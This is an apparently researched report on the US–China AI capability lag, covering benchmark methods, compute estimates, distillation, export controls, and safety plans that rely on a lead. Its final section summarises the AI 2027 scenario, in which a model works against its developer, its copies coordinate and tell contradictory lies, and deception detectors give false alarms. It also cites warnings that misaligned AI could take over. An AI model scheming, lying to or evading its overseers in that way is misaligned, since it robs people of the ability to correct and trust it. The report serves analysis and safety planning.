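Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page collects its dated estimates for those models, and a separate series covers Chinese models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

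| Source | Date | Models behind | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | about 5 |
| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
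| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI's October figure for hacking predates Kimi K3.1 Pro by a week. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, on three simulated networks, and judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

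CAISI estimates ability in the way that examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about one time in 15. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what a model can do.

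CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which may want evidence that its export controls are working. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. AISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was closest to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports a much smaller gap. According to MeriTalk (2026), the 2026 edition called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the top American model only slightly ahead in March. Caixin Global (2026) reports that this model was Claude Opus 4.6, rated 1,503, which was 2.7% ahead of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, the top Chinese model. The ratings come from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers.

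A percentage difference in ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the 2.7% gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The difference of about 40 points is more useful, because it implies that people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The two models are close on the questions that visitors to Arena ask, but many of those questions are too easy to separate the best models.

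### The gap since 2023

In 2023 the best Chinese models trailed by nearly 20 percentage points on a broad knowledge exam, according to Scientific American. The Next Web (2026) compares gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in May 2023 with a gap of 2.7% in 2026. The earlier figures are probably exam results, while the later one is a percentage of a score based on votes, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's series uses the same scale throughout, and its estimates of the lag have ranged from four to 14 months.

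The lag shrank quickly until DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on 17 sets of tests, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. The American lead on Arena grew from 0.4% in February 2025 to 2.7% by March 2026. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in the first part of 2026. The lag in hacking ability shrank, however. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026.

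Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of website coding, but it was far behind the leading American models in tests of hacking. Axios responded to the coding result with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also scored 32.2% on a test of writing working exploits, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

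The gap changed again in the autumn. American companies released several strong models in September, and the best open-weight model fell 12 points behind on a second Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap to three points, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of the movement may be due to Artificial Analysis changing the tests in this index from time to time.

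The gap narrowed a lot between 2023 and early 2025, and has since widened and narrowed without a clear trend. Depending on which two dates are compared, the models can appear to be converging or diverging.

### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

Some tests have become too easy to show a gap. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 solved between 95% and 99%, about the same as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. An index that averages easy tests with harder ones will understate the gap.

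Developers can also train their models on problems like those in well-known tests, and they choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, but scaling01 points out that none of them covered hacking, chemistry or long documents. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. This difference is a good reason to trust the shorter lags less, though it doesn't prove that developers trained for the tests, since private tests may also cover harder or longer tasks.

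The choice of tests also changed the measured gap in 2024. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed models in July, which means it matched GPT-4o. According to SemiAnalysis, open models didn't match GPT-4o until DeepSeek released V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Alibaba released a Qwen3 model with nearly the same Epoch AI score that July, 100 days after o3's release and 217 days after its announcement, though OpenAI may have improved o3 between those two dates. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public got a model of about that strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Chinese companies also use models internally before releasing them, but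 scaling01 thinks American companies hold theirs back longer, partly for safety testing, which could add about a month to the true lag.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says he thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open models with similar test scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. Tests usually record whether a model solved a neat, well-described problem, but customers' problems are often messy and poorly described.

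### Why the lag may be shorter than it looks

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's account of how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the parameters. AISI found that the published model lagged by about five months, so the best hacking model Moonshot could have released would probably have lagged by less.

Evaluators may also get less out of Chinese models than a determined user would. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

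Price also matters, because a cheap model can make up for some unreliability by trying again. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models managed six or seven. If each Kimi K3 attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But retrying works only when failures do no harm and the user can recognise a success. The simulated network had no defenders, while those of a real network might notice the first failed attempt. Nor does retrying help a model that always gets stuck at the same step.

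### The gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The national lead is the time it takes China's best model to match America's best. A company's lead is the time it takes any rival, including American ones, to match its best model, so it cannot be longer than the company's lead over China and is often much shorter. The scores and dates that Epoch AI publishes show the difference.

| Release date | Company | Model | Epoch AI score |
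|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 153.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
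| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

OpenAI matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, and Anthropic matched it in 79. Five months after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 still had not matched it. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day. Google passed both two weeks later, and OpenAI retook the lead two weeks after that.

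The American companies have not always been so close. By the strict rule, Anthropic took 182 days to match GPT-5, as long as many estimates of China's lag. But Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.11 points of GPT-5 after 109 days, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty of several points in each score. When scores are this close, the order of the three companies in any given month is partly luck.

The nearest rival to a leading American lab is sometimes Chinese. On 23 October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). By that measure, Anthropic's three-point lead over Moonshot, its nearest competitor, was also America's lead over China.

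Unreleased models make company leads even harder to measure than national ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest public score in late April, but scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have scored slightly higher, at about 161. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for eight weeks by then. OpenAI's staff presumably also had GPT-5.5 before its release, and neither company has published the dates that would show which was ahead.

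## Why models converge when chip supplies do not

Chinese developers stay within months of the American leaders while using a small fraction of the computing power. The exact fraction is uncertain because no government publishes a full count, so researchers estimate the totals from sales figures, customs records, power contracts and reports of smuggling.

### Compute on each side

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad.

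| User | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |
| All Chinese companies | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk attributes about 1 million of China's 2.8 million to renting abroad, 900,000 to Chinese factories, 460,000 to legal purchases and 450,000 to smuggling. The rented part is the largest and least certain, and the American rule restricting it is less than a month old. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's models would need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the second method involved even more guesswork.

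The Chinese row covers the whole country, including companies that train no leading models, so comparing countries is fairer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the ratio at five to one for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, put it at ten to one.

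The compute gap between individual companies can be wider than the gap between their countries. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### From a gap in chips to a gap in months

A model's ability depends on how much compute its developer used and how efficiently. Researchers combine the two as *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, it triples the effective compute of the same chips.

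Suppose the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold every year, and the follower always has 1/*r* as much. The follower then has today what the leader had *L* years ago, when the leader's total was smaller by a factor of *g*^*L*. Setting *g*^*L* equal to *r* gives

*L* = ln *r* / ln *g*.

If the leader has eight times as much compute and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the lag is 0.84 years, or about ten months. Each doubling of the compute ratio *r* adds ln 2 / ln 12 years, or about 3.3 months. By this formula, Chinese developers could lose half of their chips and fall only that much further behind.

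The earlier formula for the delay in a chip stock is the same relation with software left out. If only chips mattered and the stock doubled every year, a side with one-eighth as many chips as its rival would be three years behind.

The figure of 12 comes from multiplying two older estimates. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and a common estimate of software progress was threefold a year. More recent figures for compute vary. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Since a few companies cannot outgrow the whole market for ever, their compute growth must eventually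 slow unless the market's growth speeds up.

Software progress is harder to measure. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and made a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table gives the lag in months for several combinations.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | *r* = 5 | *r* = 7 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold (chips 2.5, software 3) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
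| 12-fold (chips 4, software 3) | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 40-fold (chips 4, software 10) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 falls well within the table's range. A large chip shortage and fast growth are therefore enough to explain a small lag, without any Chinese breakthrough or American blunder. But the range is so wide that it would have included most plausible measurements, so the match is weak support for the formula.

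Faster growth shortens the lag, which can make the follower seem closer than it is. In every cell of the *r* = 10 column, the follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, whether the lag is 14 months or seven. When progress is fast, models a few months apart differ greatly in ability.

### Three assumptions

The formula assumes that both sides use the same methods at the same time. Suppose instead that the follower learns each method *d* years late, while better methods multiply effective compute *a*-fold a year. The lag becomes

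(ln *r* + *d* × ln *a*) / ln *g*.

With *a* = 3 and *g* = 12, learning everything six months late adds only 2.7 months, because the follower's chips keep improving in the meantime.

The side with more chips may still gain more from shared methods. Epoch AI's review cites an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. At a small scale the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result, and at 30 times that scale it needed 26 times less. If many methods behave like this, the leader gains more from each, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives.

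The formula also assumes that both sides devote the same share of their compute to their best models. In 2025, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used this point to explain why it expected China to trail by only three to six months through 2028 despite a fivefold shortage of compute. American chips were spread among rival companies, so if Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips in a single project, that project would have about 10% of the world's AI compute, against 15–20% for the leading American company. By the formula, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 implies a lag of two or three months. This depends on China pooling its chips, and in 2025 Epoch AI described Huawei's chips as fragmented across many developers.

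Progress is also uneven. A sudden advance such as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, opens a gap, but everyone who copies it can then catch up quickly. The lag between rivals' models can halve or double within months while the ratio of their chip supplies stays the same.

### How methods travel

Chinese laboratories would need to be more inventive than American ones to overtake them with a tenth of the compute, and Epoch AI doubts that they can be. Testing ideas also takes chips, and American companies pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

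Copying an AI advance is easier than making it first. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, and anyone can learn something about a model by using it. Sometimes the most useful information is that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its announcement, although little information about it was public.

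Methods and models pass between American and Chinese companies in both directions, which limits how much the exchange helps China. American companies read Chinese papers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the American start-up Cursor had built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

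*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. With the paper's illustrative numbers, that share is about 11%, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the initial progress of a follower six months behind. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. That would explain why followers tend to bunch a few months behind a leader without passing it. Gan derived the 81% from an assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measuring it.

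Open-weight models spread methods even faster, because other developers can improve on a finished product. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, especially among small models. They also found that, around major American policy events, developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, more often. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project a week for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save compute.

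Both findings are consistent with the controls having pushed China towards openness and thrift. But interest in language models was growing rapidly everywhere in those years, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to give models away, so some of the shift would probably have happened without them.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 made many people doubt that chips mattered. It appeared in January 2025, within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its "speculative guesstimate" is that o1 took ten times as many.

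A tenfold saving in a few months is faster than even Epoch AI's best guess for software progress. This may be partly because the o1 figure is wrong. It is probably also because reasoning was new, and the early gains from a new technique are easy to get once somebody else has shown that it works.

DeepSeek also had more chips than the first headlines implied. It reported a budget of $6 million, while AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. The two figures probably count different things, since a final training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's hardware. DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. Its success is therefore better evidence that the limit was badly drawn than that a company can do without good chips. DeepSeek later fell back, and CAISI put its V4 Pro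 eight months behind the American leaders in spring 2026.

### Distillation

Distillation is the method most likely to help the follower much more than the leader. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. This saves it much of the computation the leader used to work out how to answer well.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, an experiment that shows the method's strengths and limits. Epoch AI compares the results on mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

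| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's score in mathematics but lost about a third of its score in science. A distilled model can therefore look closer to its teacher on a well-chosen test than it is in general use.

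Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. In the formula, a threefold saving could reduce an eightfold compute shortage to 2.7-fold and cut the predicted lag by about half, from ten months to under five.

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its Claude models' answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, which would be more than enough, since developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion. But to build a good reasoning model, a distiller still has to run its own large-scale training by trial and error, which requires chips.

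Distillation cannot make a follower's model better than the model it learns from, and it works only on models that the follower can use. A company that keeps its best model to itself for four months adds about four months to the follower's lag, but it also gives up four months of sales of that model.

### Controls on the models themselves

Washington can restrict access to models as well as chips. A January 2025 rule, which the Commerce Department never enforced, would have required licenses to export the parameters of the most advanced models. It would not have stopped a Chinese company from opening an account and querying the models.

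In June 2026 the department went much further. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an export control directive that required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off worldwide. Allied governments and companies that relied on them got no notice, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October article on the administration's "de facto" licensing of AI models.

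The government was apparently concerned about hacking. An earlier preview of Anthropic's best model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Access was cut off for only a few weeks, too short a time to tell whether such an order would slow Chinese developers, and the order mostly hurt American customers and allies. A lasting version would need identity checks on every user. It would also have to cover every American company with a comparable model, or distillers would switch suppliers. The Business Times' November report on Moonshot lists a "distillation crackdown" beside the chip curbs as a threat to Chinese developers.

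Such an order also does not restrict models that Chinese companies publish. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published in November, attacked simulated networks about as well as an American model from June. Withholding American models might therefore have kept that level of hacking ability from foreign users for about half a year.

### Why the best-equipped still arrive first

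Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities can spread widely while the same few companies keep reaching new ones first. As chips and methods improve, training a model to a given standard costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More developers can therefore afford the same ability every year, which they call the *access effect*. The same improvements let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model every year, which they call the *performance effect*.

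Suppose three developers have $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million to spend on training, and the cost of training a model of a given ability falls tenfold every year. The second developer can match today's $1 billion model in one year, and the third can in two. By then the richest can train a model that would cost $100 billion today. If costs fall only threefold a year, the poorest developer needs more than four years to match today's $1 billion model.

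Pilz and colleagues list several exceptions to this argument. Where performance has a ceiling, followers catch up permanently. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is now worth almost nothing. A developer that releases its model's parameters also lets others skip the cost of training. But leaders may widen the gap by using their profits to outspend rivals by more each year, or by keeping their best methods secret.

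Because of the access effect, a fixed shortage of chips under export controls cannot deny China a particular ability for long, though the performance effect means it can still keep China from having that ability first.

### What chips still decide

A developer can run only as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. This limit is central to *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a 2025 essay Lennart Heim wrote at the think tank RAND. Heim argues that controls affect a whole economy more than a single training run, just as a country with few production lines can still build one fine car but not many. He compares AI systems to remote employees and estimates that the United States could field about ten times as many as China. That advantage would apply to drug discovery, factory planning, hacking and AI research even if both sides' models were equally good.

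The shortage is real. Tech Buzz China estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that one Nvidia B300 can handle roughly as many questions as three to five of DeepSeek's Huawei Ascend chips.

Chinese models are nonetheless popular. In mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were all Chinese, according to Fortune. Many of them are open-weight, so American data centres can run them, which partly frees their use from China's chip shortage. But OpenRouter covers only a small part of AI use, since most of Claude's users never go through it. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI estimated in October.

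Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold to better algorithms. At the threefold rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute could, in less than two years, run the work its rival runs today. The compute shortage therefore matters most for the newest and most demanding uses, such as large teams of agents that work for days.

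Chips also limit the number of experiments a lab can run. Epoch AI found that the final training run uses a minority of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A follower that copies proven methods should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's accounts fit that expectation but Z.ai's do not, and two companies are too little evidence to settle the question.

This limit could become much more important as AI systems take over research. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on coding agents roughly every month. If the leader uses its extra chips to speed up software progress and its rival cannot copy the results, the two no longer share the same *g*, and the lag is no longer constant. With 20-fold growth for the leader and 12-fold for the follower, the lag would grow by about two months every year. The AI Futures Project expects compute to limit this process too. In its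 model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold.

The largest models need the largest sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each country's biggest training run were in proportion to these sites, the formula would put China 13 months behind. Chinese companies have been able to get around this by renting clusters in Southeast Asia. The distance from Beijing should matter little, because the heavy traffic runs between chips inside one data centre, though ChinaTalk doubts the clusters' value for large-scale training because signals take time to travel from China. The new licensing rule is a greater obstacle than distance.

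### What the small lag says about the controls

The quality of Chinese models is weak evidence that the controls failed, though many people treat it as proof. A lag of five to ten months is about what a seven- or eightfold shortage of compute would produce, so it is compatible with controls that work well. The lag would count against the controls if Chinese developers had nearly as many chips as American ones, but every estimate contradicts that. The controls did fail at times to keep out particular chips, such as the H800 and those TSMC made for Huawei, but China still has a small share of the world's compute.

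Others argue that the controls have not yet had much effect. Heim noted that training clusters keep growing, and that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Chinese companies have relied partly on stockpiled memory, legally bought chips and rented computing power, all of which are now running short. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap with American models may be widening.

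Heim also expected China to match American models during 2025. It did not, so the early effect of the controls may have been larger than he thought. Under the formula, if the ratio of compute rose from seven to 20, the lag would grow by about five months, and only after the new ratio had lasted for some time. Automated research could make it grow faster. If the lag shrank while the shortage worsened, that would be good evidence that chips matter less than the formula assumes.

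The gap would probably be smaller without the controls, though the effect may be modest. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. With 12-fold growth, a 60% higher price adds a little over two months of lag. The rest of the compute shortage would come from Chinese companies' lower spending.

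That is probably too low, because Chinese companies cannot buy all they want even at the higher price, and might have invested more if they could. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that in 2026 the United States would add ten times as much compute as China if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Nvidia could sell China its advanced chips freely. If ratios like these lasted, China would lag by 11 months in the first case and three in the second. The controls would then add about eight months to the lag, or five if effective compute grows 40-fold a year.

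Even the higher figure assumes that Beijing would have let the chips in. Beijing refused to admit most of the H200s that Washington approved, which suggests that some of the shortage would have remained.

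## Safety plans that depend on a lead

Estimates of how much the export controls lengthen China's lag range from about two to eight months. Some people who work on AI safety plan to use those months. They want the leading developer to stop improving its models when they become dangerous, and to make them safe before a rival catches up.

The danger these plans address begins when AI systems do most of the research on their successors. Progress could then speed up enormously, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would do what its makers intend, a problem known as alignment.

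### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known plan of this kind in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, suggests that the leader may have to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to aligning it. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years would give the United States time to do this, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety because neither side would dare to stop. He thought an arms control treaty would be unstable in a tight race, since either side could gain a huge edge by cheating. He wanted Washington to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning.

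In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the dated forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a matter of national security, but it has since loosened some of its chip controls.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar case. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, move quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. A few months later he described two possible futures. If China got millions of chips, both countries would have the most powerful AI; otherwise, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. He called well-enforced export controls the "most important determinant" of which future happens. 404 Media quoted him in *Anthropic CEO Says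 Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* and objected that there were choices besides an American or a Chinese dystopia. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worried about racing, but that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, comes closest to a plan for using a lead. According to Semafor's summary in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, democracies must outpace autocracies yet move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. He wants a somewhat slower pace rather than a full stop. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent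 with Amodei's earlier statements.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario that includes a pause. In September 2027, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 speeds up research on algorithms about 50-fold, so a year of progress takes a week. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind. In one of the two endings, a committee of company and government officials votes six to four to slow down. Researchers stop the copies of Agent-4 from coordinating, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They replace it with a weaker model that reasons in readable English.

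In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American lead is gone by December. OpenBrain still has an advantage only because the president has used an emergency law to shut down the leading projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, while its Chinese rival has 10%, and China starts to want a deal. AI 2027 describes this ending as preferable to the other, in which OpenBrain races on, but does not present it as a recommendation.

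Their July 2026 recommendation relies much less on a lead. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the new scenario calls for a "verified slowdown" by both countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of both scenarios, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe.

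Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had sorted the options in October 2025 by how much time each would give.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rival governments, under a strong agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which makes a lead a top security priority | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company alone | 2–9 months |
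| D | A few people inside the leading company | Almost none |

*AI 2040* uses the same letters for its plans. According to TIMEWELL's *What Is AI 2040?*, Plan B includes sabotaging China's AI programme to protect the lead, Plan C is called "Burn the Lead", and Plan D is to keep racing at full speed, "as we are now". Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since drafted a technical roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, American or foreign. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the plan's most likely result.

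### Carrying out a pause

A leader has to know how long it can pause without losing its lead. This year's estimates of China's lag range from under two months to about ten, so a cautious leader would plan on the low end. *The Scramble* describes a hypothetical emergency meeting on advanced AI at which an American president asks how much more time the country needs.

A lag measured in months can also understate the time available, because the rival may move more slowly than the leader did. In the *AI 2027* story, AI speeds up Chinese research tenfold in August and American research 25-fold. At those rates, China would need about five months to make the two months of American progress that separate them.

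The leader must also recognise when to stop. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally pause when AI becomes just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work from people. Stopping earlier would leave the researchers with weaker assistants, and going further would probably gain little because people would have to slow the AI down to check its work. A company would need reliable tests to notice that point, which it could pass within weeks during an intelligence explosion. The evidence may also be ambiguous. In *AI 2027*, detectors that scan Agent-4's internal activity for thoughts of deception also give false alarms, so executives can argue for continuing at almost full speed.

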